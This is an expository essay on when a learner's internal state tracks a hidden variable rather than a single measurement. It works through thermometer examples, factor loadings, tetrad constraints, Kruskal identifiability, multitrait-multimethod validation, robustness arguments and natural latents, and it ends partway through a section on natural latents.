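# When an Internal Representation Is an Abstraction of a Hidden Variable and When It Is Only a Measurement

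## Hidden variables, measurements and the states inside a learner

A latent variable, or hidden variable, is a quantity that affects what a system observes but that the system never observes directly. The temperature of a room is latent for anyone who has only thermometers to go by, and a predator's distance is latent for the animal that hears it. Psychologists would say the same of the intelligence behind a set of test scores. The system observes measurements, which are quantities that depend on the latent variable and on other things. People, animals and machine-learning systems respond to hidden quantities through measurements and the internal states those measurements produce. Researchers in statistics, philosophy, neuroscience and machine learning have asked when such a state represents the hidden quantity and when it represents only one of the measurements. They often call the first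 case "abstraction", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### One room, three instruments

Suppose a room contains a mercury thermometer, an electronic temperature sensor and a lightly dressed person who shivers more the colder it gets. All three can be used to measure the room's temperature. Shivering is a crude measure, but anyone who has watched this person in rooms of known temperature can use the amount of shivering to roughly estimate the temperature in degrees.

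All three readings depend on the temperature, and none depends on it alone. Mercury takes a while to catch up with a sudden draught. The sensor's electronics jitter. A person with a fever shivers in a warm room. Statisticians gather these other influences under the name of noise, or error, and in the simplest case write

reading = temperature + error,

with a separate error for each instrument. Some error is random and averages out over repeated readings. Some is systematic, like a scale that the factory printed half a degree too low, and no amount of repetition removes it.

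Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, calls a variable latent, or hidden, for those cases in a data set that contain no values of it. On his account, temperature was latent until accurate thermometers let scientists treat the readings as its values. He grants in a footnote that modern thermometers still err, but he neglects the error for his purposes because it is tiny next to that of a questionnaire. A learner whose instruments may break cannot ignore measurement error, so temperature stays latent for it however accurate the instruments usually are.

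The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as "the room is at 20 degrees, give or take half a degree". Getting from the digits to the claim takes assumptions about how the instrument works and what else might be acting on it, so the claim can be false even when the digits are clear.

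### Two learners that act alike

A learner is any system, animal or machine, whose inner workings change with experience. Two learners, each in its own copy of the room, have learned to run a heater when the room is below 18 degrees and a fan when it is above 25. Each receives all three instrument readings and holds one inner number that controls the heater and the fan. The copying learner's number is the electronic reading, and the pooling learner's is the median, or middle value, of the three readings.

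| Situation | True temperature | Mercury | Electronic | Shivering | Copying learner's state | Pooling learner's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold morning | 16 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 17 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Mild afternoon | 20 | 20.4 | 19.9 | 19 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Mild afternoon, sensor stuck | 20 | 20.4 | 35 | 19 | 35 | 20.4 |
| Cold night, sensor still stuck | 16 | 16.3 | 35 | 17 | 35 | 17 |

While all the instruments work, both learners run the heater on the cold morning and leave everything off in the afternoon, so someone who watched only their behaviour could not tell them apart.

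Looking inside helps less than one might expect, because the inner number is an internal representation in both learners. It carries information about something, and the system uses it for that reason. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that scientists conflate when they say that a state represents something: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. The usual tool for finding information in a usable format is decoding, in which a researcher fits a simple formula, often a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons, that recovers a variable from the internal state. The formula is kept simple because a state can contain information that is not yet in a usable format. The output of the retina, for example, contains the information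 about which object a person is looking at, but a weighted sum cannot extract it, and later stages of the visual system have to rework the signal first.

Successfully decoding information from a system does not show that the system uses it. Suppose the copying learner also held a spare number that recorded the mercury reading but affected nothing else. A researcher could decode the temperature accurately from that number, even though the heater never responded to it. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting an inner number to 30 and checking whether the fan starts. Neuroscientists have done the equivalent with monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is moving. Baker and colleagues recount that interventions on MT, a motion-sensitive brain region, change the monkeys' decisions.

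Neither technique distinguishes the two learners under ordinary conditions, because the inner number drives the fan in both and a decoder recovers the temperature from both. Relying on one instrument can even be more accurate than combining several. If the mercury thermometer, the sensor and the shivering have independent errors with typical sizes of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.5 degrees, a learner that copies the sensor would typically be off by 0.2 degrees. One that takes the plain average of all three readings would be off by about 0.53, because shivering is a much less accurate measure. In this case, training that rewards only accuracy under ordinary conditions would favour the learner that copies the sensor.

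### Breaking the sensor

The sensor fails and sticks at 35 degrees while the room stays at 20. The copying learner's state jumps to 35 and its fan starts. The pooling learner's state moves only from 19.9 to 20.4, and nothing turns on. At night both rooms cool to 16. The copying learner's state is still 35, so its fan keeps running in a room that needs heat. The pooling learner's state falls to 17 and its heater starts.

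During the failure, the reading changed in the afternoon while the temperature stayed constant, and the temperature changed overnight while the reading stayed constant. The copying learner's state followed the reading both times, which makes it a single-measurement feature: a representation that follows one measurement and is wrong when that measurement diverges from the latent variable. The pooling learner's state followed the temperature. A representation that follows the latent variable whichever measurement carries the information is an abstraction in the strict sense. The basic way to tell the two kinds apart is to make a measurement diverge from the variable it normally tracks and check which of them the state follows.

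This method can miss a copy. If the learners had controlled only a heater, the afternoon failure would not have changed their behaviour, because 35 and 20.4 are both above 18, and only the cold night would have exposed the copy. Breaking a single instrument also proves little, because a third learner that copied the mercury thermometer would behave correctly throughout the episode and fail only when the mercury thermometer broke. The experimenter therefore has to break each instrument in turn.

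Taking in several readings is not enough either. The plain average of 20.4, 35 and 19 is 24.8, which is almost five degrees too high and two tenths of a degree short of starting the fan. The average depends partly on the temperature and partly on the broken sensor, which suggests treating abstraction as a matter of degree. The median does better because it discards an outlier, but it needs a majority of the readings to be roughly accurate. If a learner had only the mercury thermometer and the sensor, and they read 20.4 and 35, those two numbers would give it no reason to prefer either. A third reading breaks the tie, and three is also an important number in the statistics of hidden variables for other reasons.

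The median of three readings can still be wrong if two of them go wrong together. Sunlight through the window could heat both the wall thermometer and the box by the door, which would make the median too high. This is a reason to use different kinds of instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an old worry about using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when they get warmer, since the thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding. We can check the mercury thermometer against one that works differently, such as one that holds a gas at constant volume. Agreement between these two would be much stronger evidence than agreement between two mercury thermometers.

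### Ignoring detail is something else

In everyday speech and in some research, "abstract" means general. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025), for instance, treats an abstract concept as less specific than the concrete concept that entails it. This usage is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish the two learners.

Suppose the copying learner stored only "warm" or "cold", depending on whether the electronic reading is above 18, instead of the exact reading. This state is about as general as a state can be, since it ignores tenths of a degree, the flicker of the display and the hour of the day. Yet with the sensor stuck, it stays at "warm" all through the cold night. A state that records the temperature to a tenth of a degree using all three instruments is far more detailed, and it still tracks the temperature when the sensor sticks.

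Averaging over time has the same limitation. One classical definition that Bollen reviews, the "true score" of test theory, is the average a measurement would have if it could be repeated endlessly on the same person, with no repetition affecting the next. Averaging removes random jitter, so the result looks cleaner and less tied to the moment, but the stuck sensor's average is still 35. A learner that smooths a single sensor's readings over an hour has a steadier copy of that sensor. Likewise, a state that signals a cat from any viewing angle has discarded a great deal of detail but may still depend entirely on sight. Baker and colleagues also mention that a state could signal a cat whether the animal sees, feels or hears it.

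The pooling learner has no direct access to the temperature either. On the afternoon when the sensor was stuck, its state was 20.4 and the room was at 20. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, make the corresponding point about psychological testing. When a psychologist uses a fitted model of intelligence to compute a person's score, the score is a function of the answers, usually a weighted sum, and there is "nothing latent" about it. The same holds for any state that a brain or a network computes from its inputs. That state is another imperfect measurement, and it can be in error as a thermometer reading can. An abstraction and a single-measurement feature are both fallible, but they are vulnerable to different failures.

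### Three questions inside one word

The term "abstraction" is confusing partly because people use it to answer three different questions: what a state is about, what statistical role it plays among the observations, and how the system arranges it in its neural activity.

Philosophers mostly ask what a state is about. When the copying learner's state is 35 in a room at 20, it can be described as a false state about the room or a true state about the sensor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a tradition, which it associates with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, that ties a state's content to its function. On this view, if the state's function is to keep the room comfortable, one could say that it was about the temperature all along and is now mistaken. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also makes the possibility of misrepresentation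 one of its criteria for a representation. But on the function-based view, even a single-measurement feature can be about the temperature, so knowing what a state is about is not enough to predict what it will do when a sensor breaks. It is a separate question whether having several routes to a state changes what the state is about.

The statistical role concerns how the readings hang together. Before anyone knows the temperature, a high mercury reading is a reason to expect a high electronic one. Once the temperature is known to be 20, the fact that the mercury stands 0.4 too high tells nothing about the sensor, provided their errors have separate causes. The readings are then conditionally independent given the temperature. With M, E and S for the mercury, electronic and shivering readings and T for the temperature,

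P(M, E, S | T) = P(M | T) × P(E | T) × P(S | T).

Bollen calls this property local independence and lists it among the most common definitions of a latent variable. Some writers call a summary with a similar property an abstraction. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the word for low-dimensional summaries that make the inner details of far-apart parts of a system independent of one another. Knowing the room's temperature makes the three readings independent, but knowing a learner's state generally does this only approximately. If the average of the three readings is 20 and the mercury reads 21, the other two must add up to 39, so the readings still depend on one another when the average is known.

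Neuroscientists often use "abstraction" to describe how activity is arranged. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) follow this usage in *How are linear representations learned?* and measure abstraction by whether changing one variable shifts the activity in the same direction regardless of the other variables' values. In the room example, the test would compare the shift in activity between 16 and 20 degrees by day with the same shift by night. The copying learner could pass perfectly if every extra degree on the electronic display moved its activity along the same line at all hours, yet it would still end up with a fan running in a cold room. The pooling learner could fail despite its better estimate of the temperature, if it encoded that estimate differently by day and by night.

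### Measurements come in, tasks go out

Both learners took in measurements and produced actions. A task is a decision or prediction that a system must produce and whose right answer depends on the latent variable. Running the heater is one, and so is warning that the pipes may freeze. Measurements and tasks both bear on the temperature, and mathematically they can look alike. In the model of Yang and colleagues there are two latent variables, with the nicknames shape (s) and colour (c), and the network's inputs x and its training targets y are separate noisy functions of them:

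x = f(s, c) + noise, y = g(s, c) + other noise.

A learner has its measurements whenever it acts, but it has the targets only during training, when they are used to correct it. The same instrument can supply either one. If the learner's job is to predict the electronic reading from the mercury and the shivering, the electronic reading is the target. If a trainer marks the learner's answers by the electronic display and the sensor sticks during training, the learner will learn to run the fan in a cool room, however many instruments it has.

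Adding tasks to a learner has a different effect from adding measurements. A learner could use the electronic reading to run the heater, guard the pipes and forecast the fuel bill, and all three answers would be wrong if the sensor stuck. A learner with three instruments and only a heater to run could get by with a state that records whether the room is above or below 18 degrees. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined adding both measurements and tasks to a thermostat. He gave it an eye to spot huddled, shivering occupants and an ear so that people could tell it how cold it was, and he also had it choose the boiler's fuel and check the weather stripping. He held that such additions, taken together, make the device's states more specifically about the temperature of the room. Because he added measurements and tasks at the same time, the example doesn't show how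 much each contributes.

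## How several measurements fix a hidden variable

People can check a thermometer only against other instruments, not against the temperature itself, and the two learners in the room had the same limitation. Still, the way several readings vary together can show how closely each one follows a variable that none of them shows directly. Two readings are too few, but three are enough if their errors are unrelated, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

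### From correlations to loadings

Statisticians usually start from the one-factor model, in which "factor" is another word for the latent variable. Call the variable L and the readings x₁, x₂ and so on. To get rid of units, put each of them on a standard scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that it has average 0 and variance 1. Each reading is then a multiple of L plus an error of its own:

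xᵢ = λᵢL + eᵢ.

λᵢ is the reading's loading. On the standard scale, it equals the correlation between the reading and L, so a perfect instrument has a loading of 1 and an instrument unrelated to L has a loading of 0. The square of the loading, λᵢ², is the share of the reading's variance that comes from L, and the rest, 1 − λᵢ², comes from the error.

The data contain neither L nor the loadings, but they do contain the correlations between readings. On the standard scale, the correlation r₁₂ between readings 1 and 2 is the average of their product over many cases:

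r₁₂ = average of (λ₁L + e₁)(λ₂L + e₂).

Multiplying out gives λ₁λ₂ times the average of L², plus terms that contain Le₁, Le₂ and e₁e₂. The average of L² is 1 by the choice of scale. The other terms average to zero if the errors are unrelated to L and the readings are conditionally independent given L. What remains is

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂.

Suppose three instruments have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their users don't know the loadings and see only the correlations, r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.45 and r₂₃ = 0.40.

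With only the first two instruments, we have one correlation, 0.72, and two unknown loadings. The true loadings (0.9, 0.8) multiply to 0.72, but so do (0.8, 0.9) and (1, 0.72). If the loadings are (1, 0.72), reading 1 has no error, so the "hidden" variable is simply reading 1, and reading 2 is a noisy version of it. More data would not help, because all of these pairs fit even a perfectly known correlation of 0.72 equally well. We therefore cannot tell from two readings whether there is a temperature behind both displays or the hidden variable is just one of the displays.

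The third instrument changes this. Multiplying two of the correlations and dividing by the third cancels everything except one loading:

λ₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81,

so λ₁ is 0.9. The same step gives 0.8 and 0.5 for the other two. If reading 1 were the hidden variable, the loadings of readings 2 and 3 would just be their correlations with it, 0.72 and 0.45, and r₂₃ would have to be 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.324. It is 0.40. Readings 2 and 3 agree with each other more than their agreement with reading 1 can account for, so they must have something else in common.

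*Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) gives the general result that, in a one-factor model, holding some readings constant weakens the correlation between two others but never removes it, unless one of the readings held constant correlates perfectly with the factor. Here, holding reading 1 constant lowers the correlation between readings 2 and 3 from 0.40 to about 0.12. Distinguishing a correlation that small from zero by the usual standard would take about 250 cases, so the third instrument can settle the matter in principle but needs a lot of data to do so in practice. It also has to respond to L, at least weakly. If its loading were zero, r₁₃ and r₂₃ would both be zero and the formula would reduce to zero divided by zero.

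In *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models*, Dunson and Crainiceanu (2026) give the same derivation and note that it does not determine the signs. Reversing the sign of L and of every loading leaves the correlations unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether L is warmth or coldness. Statisticians still call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it except for harmless changes like this one. In that sense, three readings identify the loadings.

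Three correlations can occasionally rule the model out as well. If r₂₃ had been 0.30, λ₁² would have been 1.08, which is impossible because L cannot account for more than 100% of a reading's variance. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) shows that even when all the correlations are positive, there may be no single variable with positive loadings that could produce them. But whenever the formula gives permissible values, the three loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is true.

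### What a fourth reading adds

Four readings have six correlations between them and only four loadings to explain them, so the model can fail. Add an instrument with a loading of 0.6. Its correlations with the others are r₁₄ = 0.54, r₂₄ = 0.48 and r₃₄ = 0.30. There are three ways to split four readings into two pairs, and each way gives a product of two correlations:

| Pairs | Product of correlations |
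|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.216 |

All three are equal because each is the product of the same four loadings. These equalities are called the tetrad constraints, and they involve only measurable quantities. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised them early in the twentieth century while studying school marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, which he took to reflect one general intelligence.

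Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied tetrad tests to two real datasets in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*. One held the scores of 301 schoolchildren on four spatial puzzles. The other held the answers of 3,997 Canadians who rated how justifiable it is to claim benefits one is not entitled to, dodge a fare, cheat on taxes or take a bribe. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and a few other observed differences, the tests did not reject, for either dataset, the hypothesis that a single hidden variable lies behind the four measurements. The variables could be spatial ability and honesty, but passing the test does not establish what they are.

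The classical constraints also assume that each reading rises in a straight line with L. Ying and colleagues simulated four readings that were conditionally independent given one variable, but gave two of them a curved response. With 1,000 cases, the classical test wrongly rejected the single variable in 99.5 per cent of runs, against an intended 5 per cent. Their own test, which allows for curves, uses a transformed version of one reading that matches a second reading, on average, at every value of a third. If one hidden variable accounts for all four readings, the match must also hold at every value of the fourth. In its flexible form, this test wrongly rejected the single variable in 0.2 per cent of the same runs.

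For both the classical test and the new one, passing is weaker evidence than failing. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) lists which hidden structures lead to which equalities. All three products are equal even if three readings measure one variable and the fourth measures a different variable that correlates with it. Suppose three thermometers measure temperature, the fourth instrument measures humidity with a loading of 0.8, and humidity correlates 0.75 with temperature. The fourth instrument's correlation with each thermometer is then the same as if it measured temperature with a loading of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so no tetrad can distinguish the two cases.

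### Hidden categories

Many hidden variables are categories, such as whether a patient has a disease or which species is calling. The arithmetic is different for these variables, but the key number of measurements is again three.

If a hidden variable has two classes and each reading is either yes or no, the unknowns are the size of the first class and, for each reading, the chance of a yes in each class. Two readings give five unknowns, but the table of their joint results has only three independent numbers. With three readings, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

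Counting in this way is only a guide. The exact condition comes from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, built a general method on it. Suppose there are K classes and three readings that are conditionally independent given the class. For each reading, write a table with one row per class, listing the probability of every possible result in that class. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Kruskal's theorem states that if the three ranks satisfy

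I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the joint distribution of the readings fixes the class sizes and all three tables, except for the names of the classes. With two classes the sum has to reach 6, and no rank can exceed 2, so each of the three readings must behave differently in the two classes. This is the categorical version of requiring that no loading be zero. Two readings never suffice, however many values they can take.

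More classes require more readings. Allman and colleagues sort the readings into three bundles and treat each bundle as one reading with many possible values, which lets them apply Kruskal's theorem to any number of readings. For yes-or-no readings, they find that 2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 are enough for K classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three readings for two classes, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. They also recall a case with three classes and four yes-or-no readings where infinitely many solutions fit the same data, even though there are 15 independent numbers and only 14 unknowns.

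The bundling result holds for almost all values of the unknowns, but it fails in special cases, such as when two classes produce identical readings. The method also requires the number of classes to be known in advance, so a naturalist cannot use Kruskal's theorem to find out how many species are calling.

### When the errors are shared

All of this rests on conditional independence, and three readings cannot test it. Go back to the three cheap instruments and suppose that some common influence, such as sunlight on both of their casings, disturbs instruments 1 and 2 together. It raises r₁₂ from 0.72 to 0.82 and leaves the other correlations alone. An observer who trusts the formula now gets

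λ₁² = 0.82 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.9225,

so λ₁ appears to be 0.96 instead of 0.9. The loading of reading 2 also goes up, from 0.80 to 0.85, while that of reading 3 drops from 0.50 to 0.47. The two instruments that err together look better than they are, and the one that errs alone looks worse. All the values are permissible, and they reproduce the three correlations exactly, so nothing in the data gives the mistake away.

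A fourth instrument with separate errors reveals that something is wrong. With its loading at 0.6 as before, the product r₁₂ · r₃₄ rises to 0.82 × 0.30 = 0.246, while the other two products stay at 0.216. But the same pattern would appear if instruments 3 and 4 shared an error instead, or if each pair measured its own variable and the two variables were correlated. An observer can't distinguish these cases from the correlations alone and has to learn about the sunlight some other way. An observer who knows about it can avoid r₁₂ and compute λ₁² = r₁₃ · r₁₄ / r₃₄ = 0.45 × 0.54 / 0.30 = 0.81, which is correct.

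Even a fourth instrument may not help if all four share a disturbance. Four thermometers in one sunny corner of a room could pass every tetrad test, but the hidden variable they measure would be the temperature of the corner, not of the whole room.

### Separating the variable from the method

Psychologists met this problem early because many of their measurements are questionnaires, and people have habits in how they fill them in. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, so the scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share either one.

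They then set four criteria. Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more than measurements of different traits by different methods, and also more than measurements of different traits by the same method. Finally, the traits should correlate with each other in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from Anderson's 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. Anderson measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box, where an animal has to get past an obstacle to reach what it wants, and with an activity wheel, where it runs. The figures in brackets are correlations between repeated measurements of the same thing, where Campbell and Fiske had them.

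| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | | | |
| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | (0.92) |

On the wheel, hunger correlates with thirst at 0.87, about as well as either measurement correlates with its own repetition. Thirst in the box correlates with thirst on the wheel at only 0.33. The tetrad products show the same pattern. Pairing the measurements by apparatus gives 0.54 × 0.87 = 0.47, pairing them by drive gives 0.48 × 0.33 = 0.16, and the remaining pairing gives 0.11. Beyond a general level of agreement, most of what the measurements share comes from the apparatus.

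A researcher who had only the wheel would not have noticed this. Anderson also used the wheel to measure sex drive, which correlated 0.69 with hunger and 0.78 with thirst. Putting the three wheel correlations into the one-factor formula gives loadings of about 0.88 for hunger, 0.99 for thirst and 0.79 for sex drive. By the standards of the previous pages, the three measurements identify one variable very well, but that variable may be little more than how much the animal runs in a wheel.

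Campbell and Fiske found that such disappointing results were typical. In one of the better sets of data, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates. Even there, the two kinds of rating correlated at only 0.46 for assertiveness, which was one of the best traits. Campbell and Fiske also thought that a large common factor could have more than one explanation. In tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with questions in words and in pictures, one general factor accounted for an estimated 61 per cent of the systematic variance. That factor could have been practical experience in workshops or, equally, skill with multiple-choice questions, since all the tests used them. They concluded that only more different methods and more different traits could show which explanation was right.

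Researchers still use the table but have not agreed on a statistical model for it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the model closest to the original idea, with one hidden factor for each trait and one for each method, often fails to give a usable answer even on artificial data generated to suit it. They also discuss Campbell and Fiske's remark that one tester's nuisance may be another's trait. For example, a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states spoils a measure of honesty, but a researcher studying conformity wants to measure that tendency. Marsh and colleagues therefore treat traits and methods symmetrically. This seems right for the statistics, since the correlations alone can't be used to tell which shared influence is the variable and which is the error. That depends on what someone wants to know or,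 for an animal or a machine, on what determines its success.

### Agreement between unrelated methods

Philosophers of science call this strategy robustness. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) describes it as using multiple ways of determining a phenomenon to "triangulate" on it, and traces it back to Aristotle. He opens with Charles Sanders Peirce's view that philosophical reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

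The standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected estimates of it from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and the estimates roughly agreed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought such agreement would be a miracle if there were no molecules (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*).

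Perrin's case differs from the one-factor model because Avogadro's number is a constant, so there is no shared variation from which to compute a correlation. The argument relies instead on the methods agreeing about the value. If molecules were a fiction, there would have been no reason for a calculation based on the colour of the sky and another based on radioactive decay to give similar numbers.

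Stegenga and Menon explain when this kind of reasoning works. Let E₁ and E₂ be two pieces of evidence for a hypothesis H. The strength of each piece is its likelihood ratio, its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If E₁ and E₂ are independent both when H is true and when H is false, their ratios multiply. Two such results with ratios of four have a combined ratio of sixteen. If the second result merely repeats the first, the combined ratio stays at four.

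The difficulty is that "independent" can mean two things. Stegenga and Menon find that philosophers usually mean that the methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, which they call ontic independence. Ian Hacking had this sense in mind when he argued that people can trust what they see through several kinds of microscope because the microscopes use unrelated pieces of physics. But multiplying the ratios requires conditional independence, which is a condition on probabilities, and ontic independence does not guarantee it.

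Two measurements can each support a hypothesis and together count against it, even when the instruments have no part or principle in common. Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a lone watchman is in a building, which might instead be empty or, less often, have a whole group inside. It installs two microphones that work on different principles, one upstairs and one downstairs. If the watchman is there, each picks up footsteps with probability 0.5 in a given minute, but both do so with probability only 0.05, because he is rarely on both floors in one minute. If he is not there, the probabilities are 0.3 for each and 0.1 for both. Footsteps from one microphone, considered alone, favour the watchman's presence with a likelihood ratio of 1.67, while footsteps from both count against it with a ratio of 0.5.

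Methods can also share an assumption that nobody notices. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron microscopes and light microscopes, after several ways of fixing the cells, and apparently in living bacteria too. Biochemists purified it, and researchers spent years looking for its function. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact, partly because of newer ways of fixing bacteria. Stegenga and Menon call the original case for the mesosome "pseudorobustness", a term that goes back to Wimsatt. A biologist of the time who listed the different microscopes would have judged the evidence diverse.

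Independence is hard to define and hard to check, because checking whether errors are unrelated given L seems to require knowing L. Several replies have been offered, but none removes the problem entirely. Stegenga and Menon point out that methods can safely share assumptions that are practically certain, as two microscopes share wave optics. Only doubtful shared assumptions threaten the argument. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree, ranging from repetition of one test to agreement between maximally different methods, and hoped only for evidence of a trait beyond what the methods share. Other philosophers give up on a general definition and ask which rival explanation of the agreement a new method could rule out. A thermometer in the shade helps if the worry is sunlight, and one of a different make helps if the worry is a factory fault.

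This last reply fits the statistics best. The tetrad products showed that a fourth reading can expose an error shared by two others if it does not share that error. People find out whether it does by studying the sunlight, glass and electronics involved, one instrument at a time. The worry remains, but as a list of specific suspicions that people can investigate, though the list may be incomplete, as it was with the mesosome.

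### What the loadings leave open

Even with independent errors, the correlations fix less than one might hope. They fix how strongly each reading depends on L in general, and not the value of L on a given occasion. Dunson and Crainiceanu give the formula for the uncertainty that remains when the loadings are known and L and the errors follow a bell curve. For one factor, the remaining variance is

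1 / (1 + Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²)).

With loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is about 6.37 and the variance is 0.136, so the best estimate of L is typically off by 0.37 standard deviations. If the three instruments read 1, 0.5 and 0 on the standard scale, the best estimate is 0.79, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value is between about 0.07 and 1.5. With the first instrument alone, the typical error would be 0.44. Adding instruments narrows the range, but only slowly if their loadings are low. It would take nearly 300 instruments with loadings of 0.5 to bring the typical error down to 0.1.

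The correlations also describe a collection of cases, such as the pupils who take a school test. Borsboom and colleagues stress that we can learn practically nothing about the processes inside any one person from a model of how people differ. We need a further assumption to get from "pupils with more ability solve more puzzles" to "this pupil would solve more puzzles if her ability rose". A learner in a room collects its cases over time, so the correlations it could use describe how one room changes, and these may not match the correlations between rooms.

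Identifying a hidden variable is harder when there is more than one. Suppose temperature T and humidity H jointly affect a set of instruments, and that they are independent and normally distributed, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (T + H)/√2 and (T − H)/√2 are then also independent and normally distributed, and a model built on them fits the data exactly as well. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that any such rotation of the factors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the data alone cannot single out temperature. One remedy is to have at least two readings for each variable that depend on that variable only. Another relies on hidden variables that are independent and not normally distributed, because rotating them changes the distribution of the data. The problem is harder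 for networks that learn nonlinear relations. None of these results establishes whether L is a real quantity or a convenient summary of the readings.

Data can determine a variable even if the learner that receives the data doesn't represent it. Over a few seasons, the readings that reach the copying learner would be enough to work out how closely each instrument follows the temperature, but the learner's inner number would still copy the electronic display.

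A learner that worked out the loadings and used them as well as possible might not be much safer. Under ordinary conditions, the most accurate weighted average weights each reading in proportion to one over its squared typical error. In that room the weights are 14 per cent for the mercury, 85 per cent for the sensor and about 1.5 per cent for the shivering. The average has a typical error of 0.18 degrees, slightly better than the sensor's own. On the afternoon when the sensor stuck, the average would have been 32.8 degrees, and the fan would have started.

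## Two conditions for a summary that different learners can share

Two learners can predict the same readings equally well and still explain them with different hidden variables. One might use temperature and humidity, while the other uses two mixtures of them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a learner can be sure that its own variable is a function of the other learner's, whatever variable the other uses. They give two conditions. The learner's own variable has to account for everything the observations share, and it has to be recoverable from separate parts of the observations.

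In their usage, a latent is any variable that a learner adds to its model of the observations. It need not be a quantity in the world, so a constant or a copy of one reading also counts.

### Mediation and redundancy

The first condition, mediation, is that the observations X₁, …, Xₙ are conditionally independent given the latent Λ, just as the instrument readings were independent given the temperature. Λ must therefore contain any information that one observation gives about another.

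The second condition, redundancy, guarantees that Λ does not contain too much. Each observation alone must determine Λ, which means that there are functions f₁, …, fₙ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

For example, if the observations are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch of the frame shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes it as "all and only" the information that the observations share, and gives the example of a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the field but unrelated within each species, and either height or colour is enough to identify the species.

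Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so we measure how far they fall short. The entropy H(A) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. The redundancy error of Λ is the largest of the values H(Λ|Xᵢ). For two observations, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂|Λ), the information they still share when Λ is known. For more than two, it is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, all given Λ.

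One way to weaken redundancy is to require only that the observations still determine Λ when any one of them is left out. We learn little about how a die is loaded from a single roll, but we learn nearly as much from any 999 of a thousand rolls as from all thousand. Wentworth and Lorell prefer to group the rolls into two halves and treat each half as one observation, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observations grows.

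The second version doesn't require the observations to determine Λ, only that each give as much information about Λ as all of them together. For two observations, this means I(Λ; X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁|X₂) = 0. A latent that satisfies both this version and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. Its value can remain uncertain even given both observations.

### Four candidates for three thermometers

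Suppose a room is either cold or warm, with equal probability. Three thermometers each display "cold" or "warm", and each is right nine times in ten, with independent errors. The errors of four candidate latents, in bits, are:

| Candidate | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The first reading | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| The full list of readings | 0 | 1.27 |
| A constant | 0.73 | 0 |
| The true temperature | 0 | 0.47 |

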